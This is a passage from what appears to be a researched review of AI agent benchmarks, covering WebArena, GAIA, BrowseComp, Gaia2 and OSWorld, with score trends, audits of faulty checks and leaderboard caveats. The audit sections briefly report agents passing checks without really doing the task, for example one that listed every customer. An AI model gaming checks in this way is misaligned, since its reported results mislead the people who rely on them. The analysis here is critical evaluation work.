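Marreed and colleagues credit these changes for the improvement, but they didn't publish a test of each change separately. Their samples, which grew from 22 to 44, 90 and 190 tasks, came from the same 812 tasks used for the final score, and the last sample covered every template. The team ran the full benchmark after the fourth round of changes, made more changes and ran it again. Some of the 61.7% therefore reflects fitting the agent to these particular sites, and it would probably do worse on sites the team had not studied.

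Other teams also gave their agents knowledge of the sites. *Surfer 2* describes its added prompts as loosely inspired by OpenAI's practice of writing a prompt for each site. ColorBrowserAgent generates notes on each site as part of its scaffold.

In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) measured how much such hints help by running GPT-5.5 on the benchmark's 165 tasks with and without a description of the usual route for the task. For a question about best-selling products in January 2023, the description told the agent to open the best-sellers report, set the period to months, enter the dates and run the report. With a limit of 25 steps, the agent completed 63 tasks with the hints and 57 without. The hints helped on 20 tasks and hurt on 14, so the net gain could easily be chance (p = 0.39). With a limit of 15 steps, the gain was three tasks. The hints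 may have helped less because the agent's scaffold already checked the effect of each action and kept notes on its progress.

Even with hints, GPT-5.5 passed WebArena's own check on only 30.91% of the tasks, although it is newer than any model in the table of records. The difference between that and 73% must come largely from the scaffold and the step budget, though WebArena-Lite is also a smaller sample. Gan and colleagues read 102 failed runs and often found the agent scrolling up and down in a loop, answering too early or leaving a form unfinished. Raising the budget from 15 to 25 steps barely helped.

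The most recent leaders also search over possible plans. WebTactix arranges the options in a tree and uses DeepSeek V3.2 in separate roles for planning, extracting information and deciding. OpAgent uses Gemini 3 Pro to plan, review and summarise, and a second model trained to find the right place to click.

### The audit behind WebArena-Verified

All the scores in the table depend on checks from 2023. El hattami, Thakkar and colleagues (2025), in *WebArena Verified*, went through all 812 tasks and found ambiguous instructions, checks that did not match the task, and string comparisons that broke easily. They kept the websites and changed the scoring:

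- The agent returns its answer in a fixed format. It states whether it looked something up, changed something or only navigated to a page, and whether it succeeded. If it couldn't finish, it gives a specific reason, where the old benchmark accepted "N/A" for any impossible task.
- A script converts dates, amounts of money and similar values into a standard form before comparing them. In one task the agent counts an online store's successful orders from January to May 2023, and "Jan", "January" and "january" now all count as the same month.
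- No language model judges the answers, so the same run always gets the same verdict.
- For tasks that change a site, the check looks at what the site's server did. It reads a log of the traffic between the browser and the site, so researchers can score an old run again without starting up the websites.

The new checks can lower a score as well as raise it. The documentation of ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* (2026), the released version of the benchmark, describes an agent that misunderstands a request for data, so it opens the right page but never reports the data. The original check passed this run because it tested only the page's URL, but the new one fails it.

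El Hattami and colleagues found that the new checks reduced the number of successful attempts wrongly marked as failures by about 11% for the one baseline agent they tested. Taken literally, this would raise the success rate only slightly. If an agent failed 60% of the tasks and a fifth of those failures were wrongly marked, an 11% reduction would add 1.3 percentage points. Steel.dev generally does not rank scores from modified checks as full WebArena results, so the records above can't be compared directly with results on WebArena-Verified.

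Two later audits suggest that the original checks rejected many good runs. Gan and colleagues had people review every run that WebArena-Lite's script had marked as failed. Across four settings with GPT-5.5, the reviewers accepted 9 to 14 more tasks out of 165, which raised the success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. In the best setting, the score rose from 30.91% to 38.18%. Common causes were correct answers in the wrong format and changes to a site that the script missed.

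Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 23 WebArena runs that had been scored as failures and judged that five had succeeded. In one, the agent had correctly listed the five of a forum's ten most popular posts that recommended a single book. Five of 23 is 22%, but with so few runs the 95% confidence interval is about 10% to 42%.

Both audits covered only failures, so they would have missed an agent that passed without doing the task, like the one that listed every customer. Gan and colleagues' corrections could therefore only raise scores, and the true success rate may be somewhat lower than the corrected one.

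Some of the remaining problems are practical. *Web$hell* (2026), a paper on a shared interface for web agents, tests on 789 of the 812 tasks in WebArena-Verified because the team could not download the copy of Wikipedia that the other 23 need. WebArena-Verified's Hard subset had 137 tasks in the benchmark's paper but has 258 in ServiceNow's current release, so a score on "Hard" means little unless the version is given.

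### Live websites

Copied websites make tests repeatable, but they are simpler than the real web. Mind2Web (2023) took its tasks from real sites but saved the pages, and the agent had to predict the next action on each one. The score compared the agent's actions with those a person had recorded, so an agent that found another valid route lost points. Zhou and colleagues cited this as one reason for building WebArena.

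WebVoyager (2024) moved testing to live sites, with 643 tasks on 15 sites such as Amazon and Google Maps. Its first agent, which ran on GPT-4V, completed 59%. By December 2024 the developers of Browser Use, an open-source scaffold, reported 89% after removing some outdated tasks, and OpenAI reported 87% for Operator a month later. Operator completed 58.1% of WebArena tasks at the time, so either it was much better on the live web or WebVoyager was an easier test.

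*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue et al., 2025) checked scores like these with Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 new tasks on 136 live websites, and had people judge every run. Operator completed about 61% of the tasks. Browser Use completed about 30%, no better than SeeAct, an agent from early 2024. The new tasks were perhaps harder, so Browser Use's drop from 89% on WebVoyager does not by itself prove that the earlier score was false. But Operator and Browser Use had nearly equal scores on WebVoyager, and they would not have ended up 30 points apart on the new tasks if WebVoyager had ranked them correctly.

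*Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the WebVoyager benchmark, reports that scores are hard to compare because some tasks were ambiguous and teams ran the test in different ways. It provides a revised version with common guidelines for testers.

Live sites also go down, load slowly or block bots. Kara et al., in *WAREX*, simulated common website failures on three benchmarks, including WebArena and WebVoyager, and found that success rates dropped significantly. WebArena's usual setup avoids most of these problems, so its scores probably overstate how well agents would do on real sites.

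Online-Mind2Web scores differ widely depending on who ran the test. The *Online Mind2Web* page of Princeton's HAL leaderboard (introduced by Kapoor and colleagues) lists 22 results that the Princeton team reproduced. The best is 42.33%, for GPT-5 in the SeeAct scaffold, and none of the models is newer than August 2025 because the team has paused its updates. *Webwright* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, spring 2026) reported 86.7% for GPT-5.4 and 84.7% for Claude Opus 4.7 on the same 300 tasks.

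Newer models probably account for part of the 44-point difference, but the scaffold also changed. Webwright gives the model a command line, where it writes short programs that control a browser and can fill in a whole form in one step, rather than acting one click at a time. Before declaring a task finished, the model must run its final program again in a fresh folder and judge its own result. Lu and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 with screenshots and ordinary clicks, and Webwright did substantially better on easy, medium and hard tasks. The budget of 100 steps mattered less, since Webwright already scored about 82% within the first 50.

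The 86.7% is less certain than the 61% for Operator. Lu and colleagues, at Microsoft and the University of Hong Kong, tested their own system and used an automatic judge to score it. For Online-Mind2Web, Xue and colleagues found that such a judge agreed with people about 85% of the time. Webwright's prompt also has the agent save screenshots of the important moments, so the agent partly chooses the evidence that the judge sees. A rise from 61% to 86.7% in a little over a year would be a large gain, but the change of judge could account for some of it.

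### Harder tests on copied websites

VisualWebArena (2024) adds 910 tasks that an agent can't complete from text alone, such as finding a product that matches a picture. In the first study, the best agent completed about 16% and people about 89%. *SCAFFOLD* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reached 36.3% with an open model of only 7 billion parameters, which learned reusable routines from its own successful runs. The same method scored 42.7% on WebArena. With a basic scaffold, the same model scored 6.2% on VisualWebArena and 8.1% on WebArena, so practice and stored routines accounted for most of the result. Dong and colleagues judged that three of 23 VisualWebArena runs marked as failures had succeeded, so its scores are probably also somewhat too low.

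*WebArena-Pro* (2026) has 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted applications, and some require the agent to listen to audio or watch video. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score, 37.0% with a budget of 50 steps, and no open model exceeded 27.7%. Odysseys, which Lu and colleagues also used, goes back to the live web with 200 long tasks that each span several sites. The instructions average 272 words. In April 2026 the best score on its leaderboard was 44.5%, for Claude Opus 4.6, and Webwright raised this to 60.1% with GPT-5.4.

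## Questions that need browsing and tools, 2023 to 2026: GAIA and BrowseComp

GAIA and BrowseComp test whether an agent can find an answer using any website, file or program it chooses. Scores rose faster on these benchmarks than on WebArena. The best GAIA score went from about 15% in November 2023 to 93.36% in June 2026, slightly above the human baseline of 92%. On BrowseComp, a harder test of web search that OpenAI released in April 2025, the best score rose from 51.5% to 90.1% in about a year. Agents did much worse on Gaia2, a successor to GAIA in which events keep happening while the agent works.

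### One GAIA question from start to finish

GAIA has 146 questions at Level 1, 245 at Level 2 and 75 at Level 3. Each question has one correct answer, which is a number, a few words or a short list. Some questions come with a file, such as a photo or a restaurant's sales spreadsheet.

One of the Level 3 questions that Mialon and colleagues published starts from NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day for 21 January 2006, in which one of two astronauts looks much smaller than the other. The agent has to find out who in the smaller astronaut's NASA group had spent the least time in space by August 2023, leaving out anyone who never flew, and for how many minutes. A person could answer it like this:

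1. Find the picture in NASA's archive. It shows Alan Bean on the Moon during Apollo 12, and the small figure is Pete Conrad, reflected in Bean's visor.
2. Look up Conrad's group. NASA selected him in 1962 as one of the nine members of Astronaut Group 2.
3. Look up how long each of the nine spent in space. Elliot See died before his first flight, so he doesn't count. Of the other eight, Ed White has the shortest time, at 4 days, 1 hour and 56 minutes.
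4. Convert this to minutes: 4 × 1,440 + 60 + 56 = 5,876.
5. Give the answer in the required format, "White; 5876".

No step takes special knowledge. The annotators who checked the questions got 87.3% of the Level 3 questions right and took 17.7 minutes on average. But an agent has to recognise a reflection, open about ten pages, remember the figures and notice that See has none. If it picks Bean instead of Conrad in the first step, it will search the wrong group and its later steps will be useless.

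Early models often lacked the tools to start on a question. When Mialon and colleagues asked GPT-4 where some Vietnamese insect specimens had ended up, it replied that it couldn't browse the internet. With a browsing tool, it found the answer, Saint Petersburg, in one search. A search engine alone rarely turned up the answer. When Mialon and colleagues typed in the questions, the first page of results contained the answer for 7.4% of Level 1 questions and none at Level 2. They had told the question writers to make sure no web page stated the answer outright.

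GAIA is easier than WebArena in one respect, since agents only have to read and click. Mialon and colleagues left out tasks such as posting a comment or booking a meeting because test runs would have spammed real websites.

### Public and private questions

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, runs a leaderboard for the GAIA questions whose answers are withheld. Developers can practise on the others. *SCOPE* (2025), a paper on agents that revise their own prompts, lists 165 public "validation" questions and 301 private "test" questions, one more private question than the original GAIA paper reports.

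The same system can score differently on GAIA's validation and test sets. *Long Term Memory* (2024) describes Omne, an agent that ranked first on the test set in October 2024 with 40.53% but scored 46.06% on the validation set. The gap could be due to chance or to tuning on the public validation questions.

Scores from GAIA's validation and test sets often appear side by side, and OpenAI announced its deep research agent without saying which set its GAIA scores came from. Red Cell Partners' *Trase Tops Hugging Face Leaderboard Again*, an investment firm's post about a competing agent, places OpenAI's result on the validation set. This fits OpenAI's scores for the three levels, which average to its overall 67.36% when weighted by the number of validation questions at each level (53, 86 and 26), but to 67.18% with the test set's numbers.

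### GAIA scores by date and level

| System | Date | Questions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with hand-picked tools | November 2023 | All 466 | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | about 15% |
| Langfun | By January 2025 | Test | 58.06% | 51.57% | 25.00% | 49.33% |
| Deep research, one attempt | February 2025 | Validation | 74.29% | 69.06% | 47.60% | 67.36% |
| Deep research, 64 attempts | February 2025 | Validation | 78.66% | 73.21% | 58.03% | 72.57% |
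| Claude Opus 4, run at Princeton | 2025 | Validation | 71.70% | 67.44% | 42.31% | 64.85% |
| CustomGPT.ai | June 2026 | Test | 97.85% | 91.82% | 89.80% | 93.36% |
| Human baseline | November 2023 | Valid questions | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 92% |

In 2024 the gains came from better models inside more elaborate scaffolds. Omne used o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, to decide whether a question needed outside information. If it didn't, o1-preview answered directly; otherwise, several agents running on GPT-4o worked on it with a web browser, a search engine, a file reader and o1-preview as a "logic expert". *Eliza* (2025), a paper on software for building agents, listed scores on the private questions of 29% for GPT-4o and 49.33% for an agent called Langfun. AutoGPT had scored 5% on the same questions in 2023.

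### How OpenAI trained deep research

OpenAI added deep research to ChatGPT on 2 February 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), the agent searches the web for 5 to 30 minutes and then writes a report with citations. It runs on an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) outlines the model's training. OpenAI created new browsing tasks. Some had known answers, and the open-ended ones had a rubric listing the criteria for a good result. The model worked on these tasks with a browser and a tool for running Python code, and a second reasoning model graded its output. Reinforcement learning then made behaviour that earned good grades more likely. OpenAI says the model learned in this way to plan a search over many steps and to backtrack when necessary.

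This replaced part of what developers of systems like Omne had designed by hand. In an interview with the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Isa Fulford and Josh Tobin, who led the deep research team, argued that training a system directly for the desired outcome gives much better results than "glu[ing] together models" that nobody has trained for the whole task. According to Inference by Sequoia's *How OpenAI Built its Groundbreaking Deep Research Product ft. Isa Fulford*, the team had seen training on maths, science and coding carry over to other subjects, and wondered what would happen if they trained on everyday tasks directly.

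The GAIA scores are only weak evidence for this argument. With one attempt per question, deep research beat the best earlier validation score of 63.64% by 3.7 points, or about six questions. The standard error on 165 questions is also about 3.7 points. OpenAI's higher figure of 72.57% comes from taking the consensus of 64 attempts at each question. This works well on GAIA because answers are short and easy to match, but it takes about 64 times as much computation. OpenAI also blocked several websites during the test because GAIA answers had leaked online.

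### GAIA scores above 90%

By April 2026, Steel.dev listed 18 entries from the official test leaderboard with scores between 86.71% and 92.36%. Most of these systems combine models from several developers, so it's hard to credit their scores to any one model. Alibaba Cloud's OPS-Agentic-Search, which is tied for first, uses Qwen, Claude, GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi models. NVIDIA's entry scored 90.37% with a small 8-billion-parameter model that passes each part of the work to specialised tools or larger models.

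CustomGPT.ai, a company that sells AI agents to businesses, announced a higher score in June 2026. In *CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness* (2026), it reports 281 correct answers out of 301 with publicly available models and no training of its own. Its scaffold treats every model output as wrong until it has passed a check, and has a series of seven fallbacks for fetching web pages. The company puts the cost at about $30,000 over five months, mostly for engineers' time.

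Hugging Face's *GAIA Leaderboard* lists the same overall score, 93.36%, and the same scores for Levels 1 and 2. At Level 3 it lists 87.76%, one correct answer fewer than the company's 89.80%. The company's figure is probably right, because the leaderboard's Level 3 score would bring the total to 280 correct answers, or 93.02%.

This result is 1.4 points above the human baseline, but on 301 questions that lead is too small to show that the agent is better. The record is probably also a little too high, because developers can submit improved versions of their agents and see how each one scores on the same private questions, and the best of many attempts usually owes something to luck. JoinAI's four versions on Steel.dev's list rose from 86.71% to 90.7%, and Hugging Face's *resultspublic* table contains 3,384 rows of test results. Submitters also don't have to include their agent's reasoning,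 so the leaderboard verifies the answers but not how an agent found them.

Independent tests gave much lower scores, though with older models. The *GAIA Benchmark* page of Princeton's HAL leaderboard lists 23 runs on the validation set, none with a model newer than August 2025. The best run, with Claude Opus 4, scored 64.85% and cost $666. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, answered one fewer question correctly for $122. Each run used one of two general-purpose scaffolds and one main model, so the scores show what a more ordinary agent could do in 2025.

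GAIA is now close to saturation. NVIDIA's entry in April 2026 was only six questions behind the leaders, and Hugging Face has closed the validation leaderboard because it was "no longer informative".

Progress on GAIA slowed after January 2025 if measured from AutoGPT's 5%, but sped up if measured from the 15% that GPT-4 reached when people chose its tools. Until January 2025, the log-odds of success rose by 0.21 a month from AutoGPT's score, or by 0.12 from GPT-4's. Afterward, they rose by 0.16 a month. Over the whole period, the rate was 0.14 to 0.18 a month, compared with 0.09 on WebArena.

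### BrowseComp: hard to find, easy to check

OpenAI designed BrowseComp's 1,266 questions to have answers that take a long search to find. One describes a fictional character who sometimes speaks to the audience, has a backstory involving selfless ascetics, is known for his humour, and had a TV show between the 1960s and 1980s with fewer than 50 episodes. The answer is Plastic Man. Anyone given the name can check the clues in a few minutes, but each clue fits many characters, so someone without the name may have to go through a long list.

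The question writers created this imbalance by working backwards from a fact to a set of clues. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research* (2025), five simple searches should not turn up the answer, and another person should need more than ten minutes to find it. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that the writers also confirmed that ChatGPT and an early version of deep research couldn't solve the questions. This screening partly explains why existing models scored low at first.

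BrowseComp questions are hard for people too. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's new browsing benchmark* reports that people answered 29.2% of 1,255 questions within two hours, and that 86.4% of those answers were correct. People therefore got about 25% of the questions right, compared with 92% on GAIA.

Steel.dev's *BrowseComp* table lists OpenAI's scores from the launch in April 2025:

| System | Could browse | Score |
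|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 0.6% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 1.9% |
| o1 | No | 9.9% |
| Deep research | Yes | 51.5% |

Web access added only 1.3 points to GPT-4o's score. The reasoning model o1 scored higher without web access than GPT-4o did with it, perhaps because o1 could recall candidates from memory and test them against the clues. Deep research, which was trained to use a browser, scored about twice as high as people. This is a much larger lead than on GAIA, but OpenAI notes that it trained deep research for tasks like BrowseComp's, so the result may overstate its advantage on other searches.

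General-purpose models soon caught up with deep research on BrowseComp. OpenAI reported 49.7% for o3 and 51.5% for the smaller o4-mini, both with browsing and Python. GPT-5 reached 54.9%, GPT-5.2 Pro 77.9% and GPT-5.5 Pro 90.1%, the highest score on Steel.dev's list in late May 2026. From deep research to GPT-5.5 Pro, the log-odds of a correct answer rose by about 0.17 a month, close to the rate on GAIA over roughly the same period.

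Nearly all of these scores are self-reported, and they depend heavily on how the agent searches. *BrowseComp-Plus* replaces the open web with a fixed collection of documents that people have checked, so researchers can change the search tool and keep everything else the same. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with a tool that ranks documents by matching words. With a tool based on a language model, it answered 70.1% correctly and needed fewer searches.

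Parallel, which sells web search for AI agents, ran GPT-5.4 in the same scaffold with different search services and a limit of 25 calls. Scores ranged from 40% with a competitor's service to 53% with Parallel's own. OpenAI reports 82.7% for GPT-5.4.

Long searches also fill up a model's context, the amount of text it can take into account at once. Many scaffolds now shorten or discard old search results to make room. Doing so raised the score of GLM-4.7, an open-weight model, from 52.0% to 67.5%. Using several agents can add a few more points. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.3% as a single agent and 88.5% as a group.

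### AssistantBench: searches people had really done

BrowseComp's questions are puzzles whose answers few people would ever need. *AssistantBench* (2024) instead collected 214 tasks from everyday life and work, starting with the recent web searches of 18 people. To find a suitable fitness class, for example, an agent would look for gyms on a map and then check the timetable on each gym's website.

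The *AssistantBench* page of Princeton's HAL leaderboard covers 15 models on 33 of the tasks, all with the Browser Use scaffold. The best, o3, scored 38.81%, and GPT-5 scored 35.23%. These scores must include partial credit, since 38.81% of 33 is 12.8 tasks. With so few tasks, the order of the top two could easily be chance, but the gap to Claude Opus 4.1 is large. Its best run scored 13.75% and cost $780, compared with $15 for o3. The newest model on the page dates from September 2025, so these results are weak evidence about agents in 2026.

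### Gaia2: events, deadlines and unclear requests

A GAIA question stays the same however long an agent takes. *ARE* (2025), a paper from Meta, introduced a platform that simulates apps such as email and shopping, where time keeps passing while the agent thinks. Meta built the Gaia2 benchmark on it. In some tasks, an email arrives partway through and changes what the agent should do, or the agent has to act at a certain time without a reminder. Others contain unclear requests, random tool failures or apps run by AI agents.

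The scoring also differs. GAIA checks a final answer, while Gaia2 uses a verifier to check every action that changes something, such as sending a message (*Gaia2*, 2026). An agent can therefore fail by doing the wrong thing even if it has found the right information.

Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* gives scores for seven abilities, and the total is their average. These are three of the settings in which Meta tested GPT-5:

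| Ability | Minimal reasoning | Low reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information | 26.2% | 64.2% | 79.6% |
| Carrying out instructions | 31.9% | 52.7% | 69.2% |
| Handling unclear requests | 20.6% | 39.6% | 51.9% |
| Adapting to events | 19.2% | 30.2% | 40.4% |
| Coping with noise and tool failures | 13.1% | 28.3% | 35.4% |
| Working with other agents | 11.5% | 24.6% | 17.9% |
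| Acting on time | 5.2% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| Total | 18.2% | 34.6% | 42.1% |

GPT-5's total of 42.1% on Gaia2 was the best of any model. It had scored 62.80% on GAIA's validation questions at Princeton, with a different scaffold and medium reasoning. GPT-5 got 79.6% on Gaia2's search tasks, and its lower total comes mostly from the abilities GAIA didn't test. More reasoning helped with nearly everything but made GPT-5 worse at acting on time, presumably because the reasoning took too long. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best score for timing, at 8.5%.

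Meta submitted all of these results itself and published the records of the runs. The latest entries are from September 2025, so newer models would probably score higher, though it's less clear that they would be faster.

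## Desktop control, 2024 to 2026: OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0

OSWorld tests whether agents can use ordinary programs on a desktop computer. The best agent scored 12.24% in April 2024 and 90.2% in July 2026, above the 72.36% that students reached. Larger step budgets, repaired tasks and shortcuts through code explain part of the rise, but probably not most of it. In June 2026 the best agent completed only 20.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, where a typical task takes a skilled person more than an hour and a half.

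### What an OSWorld task involves

OSWorld's 369 tasks run on Ubuntu, a version of Linux. Xie and colleagues took many of them from forums, tutorials and how-to sites. The tasks use free programs such as the LibreOffice suite, the image editor GIMP and the email client Thunderbird, and 101 involve more than one program. The median task took the students 112 seconds.

In its review of OSWorld, the research organisation Epoch AI quotes a typical spreadsheet task, in which the agent has to fill every blank cell in the range B1:E30 with the value in the cell above it. Before the agent starts, a script boots a virtual machine (a simulated computer), copies in the spreadsheet and opens it in LibreOffice. The agent sees a screenshot and replies with a line of Python for pyautogui, a library that moves the mouse and presses keys. It might click the cell just above a gap, hold Shift while clicking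 the last blank cell below it, and press Ctrl+D to fill the selection downwards. After each action it gets a new screenshot. When it has filled every gap and saved the file, it issues the command DONE. The agent can also issue FAIL to report that a task is impossible, which is the right answer for 30 of the 369 tasks.

A second script then fetches the file from the virtual machine and checks its contents. Xie and colleagues wrote 134 checking functions for the benchmark, compared with five in WebArena. As in WebArena, only the result is checked, so the agent could also fill all the gaps at once by typing a few lines of Python into a terminal.

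Most tasks are about this simple. Epoch AI cites an analysis by Abhyankar and colleagues, who counted the minimum number of clicks, key presses and text entries each task requires. The median is six, and only 12% of tasks need more than 20. One of the longest, marking a set of multiple-choice exams and entering the scores in a spreadsheet, takes 104.

### Scores of single models and scaffolded systems

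On the benchmark's website, Xie and colleagues separate single models from agentic frameworks, which typically use a general model to plan and a second model to find where to click. The table below shows the record scores in both groups. The first score comes from the original study. The rest are verified scores from the *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the maintainers' list by Yutori, a company that also develops its own agent. The single models on that list had neither an accessibility tree nor a separate tool for running code. An empty cell means that nobody set a new record.

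| Date of entry | Best single model | Best scaffolded system |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4 with accessibility tree, 12.24% | |
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, 43.9% | Agent S2.5 with o3, 56.0% |
| August 2025 | | CoACT-1, 60.8% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 62.9% | Agent S3 with GPT-5, 69.9% |
| December 2025 | | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, 72.6% |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5, 63.3% | |
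| February 2026 | | HIPPO Agent with Claude Opus 4.5, 74.5% |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 72.1% | |
| April 2026 | Holo3, 80.4% | OpenAPA with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 78.3% |
| May 2026 | | Pointer Agent with Claude Opus 4.7, 83.6% |
| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1, 80.7% | Intelligence Indeed Agent, 90.2% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 86.0% | |

The dates show when an entry joined the verified list, sometimes months after the model came out. Anthropic released its first computer-use model in October 2024, and OpenAI followed in January 2025 with the computer-using agent behind Operator. The list starts in July 2025 and has no entry for that first Anthropic model. When the maintainers ran OpenAI's agent that July, it scored 31.3%. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored 35.8%.

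Step budgets also grew. GPT-4 had 15 steps per task in 2024, while nearly all the later records come from runs with 50 to 150. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. At the original 15-step budget, the best single model's score rose from 12.24% in April 2024 to 42.9% in October 2025. The gain is larger among agents that worked from screenshots alone, because the best of those scored 5.80% in the original study.

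The original version of the record-setting Agent S3, described in *Agent S* (2024), read both the accessibility tree and screenshots and ran on GPT-4o or Claude 3 Sonnet. Its successors on the verified list no longer use the tree. Every scaffolded system that set a record from CoACT-1 onwards could run code as well as click.

Holo3, which the French developer H Company trained specifically for computer use, led the whole list, including scaffolded systems, for a month in spring 2026. It has 35 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models. By August the best scaffolded system led the best single model by about four points, down from about seventeen a year earlier.

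Developers have since claimed slightly higher scores for single models. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports 86.2% for a model from Alibaba's Qwen team, and 87.6% for a larger version with more than a trillion parameters. Both take only screenshots as input. The XLANG Lab, which maintains OSWorld, worked on this model with the Qwen team, so the report isn't an outside check. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), from a Shanghai company, gives 88.6% for the company's own model in November.

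From April 2024 to the summer of 2026, the log-odds of success rose by 0.14 a month for single models and 0.16 for scaffolded systems. These rates are close to the rate on GAIA and higher than the rate on WebArena, but they are not adjusted for the larger budgets or the changes to the tasks.

### Training models on desktop software

Xie and colleagues suggested in 2024 that models did badly because they had seen few examples of people using software click by click. Developers have since produced such examples in large numbers. The NorthCUA team's training data includes more than four million interface steps across dozens of applications. The team collected most of them by running agents on tasks and keeping the successful attempts.

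The Qwen team built about 40,000 tasks with automatic checks, in copies of websites and in everyday and professional desktop programs. It also recorded people doing longer pieces of work. The model learned first from demonstrations and then through agentic reinforcement learning, in which it attempted each task several times and a script scored the final state of each attempt. Training made the actions in better-than-average attempts more likely and those in worse attempts less likely. The team chose tasks by giving the model eight tries at each one and keeping only those it passed at least once but not every time. When the model always passes or always fails a task, no attempt scores better than the others, so it has no better attempt to learn from.

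The score rose from 73.3% for Qwen3.7 to 86.2% for Qwen-CUA. In the last round, reinforcement learning raised the score on a separate set of tasks from 73.4% to a peak of 77.0%. This suggests that the demonstrations and the wider range of software contributed more than the reinforcement learning, although the two comparisons use different tasks. The rise also fits Xie and colleagues' explanation for the low scores of 2024, but it doesn't test that explanation separately, because the Qwen team changed the data and the training together.

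### When agents passed the human baseline

A scaffolded system first passed the 72.36% baseline on 11 December 2025, when Agent S3 scored 72.6%. It made ten attempts at each task and chose among them. The same scaffold averaged 66.0% over five runs when it used Claude Opus 4.5 and made one attempt per task. In February 2026, Lenovo's HIPPO Agent became the first scaffolded system to pass the baseline with a single attempt per task, scoring 74.5%. Among single models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell about one task short in March. Holo3 and Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, passed the baseline on 20 April 2026.

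These dates are approximate because most entries on the list come from a single run. *SoftwareGym* (2026) reports three runs of ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro on the same 244 OSWorld tasks, with scores of 72.6%, 70.1% and 68.5%, so the same agent could score above the baseline in one run and below it in another. By August 2026 the leaders were 14 to 18 points above the baseline, too large a gap to be due to chance.

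But the baseline is weak. The students had never used the programs in the test, and they took it in 2024, before the maintainers repaired hundreds of faults. Some of the students' failures presumably came from unclear instructions and broken checks that have since been fixed. The maintainers still compared agents with the students' old score when they published the repaired benchmark. Agents now beat those beginners, but there is no evidence on how they compare with experienced users on the current tasks.

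### The repairs of July 2025

According to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), about ten people spent roughly two months fixing more than 300 reported problems in the benchmark. Many of the reports came from companies testing their own agents on it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and ByteDance.

Changes to websites caused many of the faults. Some sites had begun to block bots, and others had changed their layout or removed a feature. One task relied on a speedtest.net button for exporting results, which the site had since removed. Other faults came from timing. One task asked the agent to paste a picture at the cursor, but if the word processor loaded slowly, the set-up script put the cursor in the wrong place before the agent started.

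The maintainers had also overlooked valid solutions. They had marked a request to change the background of the code editor VS Code as impossible, but an agent could do it by installing an extension. Some instructions were also unclear. "Fill all blank cells" could mean the whole sheet or part of it, which is probably why the spreadsheet task now names the range B1:E30.

The XLANG Lab says it tried to keep old and new scores comparable by mostly changing the checks and editing instructions only when necessary. Epoch AI describes a larger change, with updates to most instructions and checks. Either way, the repairs make the April 2024 score of 12.24% hard to compare with the July 2025 score of 43.9%.

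The repairs alone don't seem to have made the benchmark easy. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model from early 2025, scored 4.4% on the repaired tasks with a limit of 15 steps, about what the best models scored from screenshots in 2024. o3 scored only 9.1% with the same limit, though it was much stronger than GPT-4 on exam questions. Scores rose mainly for newer models, particularly those whose developers had trained them to use computers.

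### What Epoch AI's review means for the trend

One of Epoch AI's reviewers went through every task, and a second reviewer checked a random sample. Their review dates from when the best score was almost 70%. They found that:

- about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal;
- in a further 30%, typed commands and Python scripts can replace much of the clicking;
- about 10% have serious errors;
- about 10% depend on live websites;
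- the maintainers had changed more than 10% of the instructions since the July 2025 repairs.

The first two findings mean that a higher score doesn't have to come from better use of the graphical interface. Epoch AI found that agents with a tool for running code scored considerably higher on the official list. An agent without such a tool can still run code by opening a terminal with the mouse. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, had no code tool but installed Python spreadsheet packages to complete a task about contact details.

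This makes the early scores hard to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 43.9% in July 2025, which it could in principle have done by passing only tasks from the 45% that require little clicking. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% in 2026, so even if it passed every task in that 45%, it must have passed about three-quarters of the others. Agents have therefore become much better at using the interface, though the size of the gain is uncertain.

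Changes to task instructions could explain only part of the later gains. Single models gained 42 points between July 2025 and August 2026. If every instruction the maintainers changed between July 2025 and the review had made its task impossible, and Claude Fable 5 passed all of these tasks after the change, that would account for about 10 of those points. Changes after the review could account for more.

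Serious errors in a task can make a correct agent fail or let a poor result pass. In one task, the reference answer for a median price is 24.93, but Epoch AI calculated 25.27, so an agent that calculates the median correctly fails. Another task asks the agent to zoom out "a little bit" on a spreadsheet, and the check accepts any reduction, even down to an unreadable 10%. The best scaffolded system failed about 10% of the tasks, which matches the share with serious errors. It probably passed some of the faulty tasks, because otherwise it would have had to pass every sound one, which seems unlikely. The maintainers may also have repaired others since the review.

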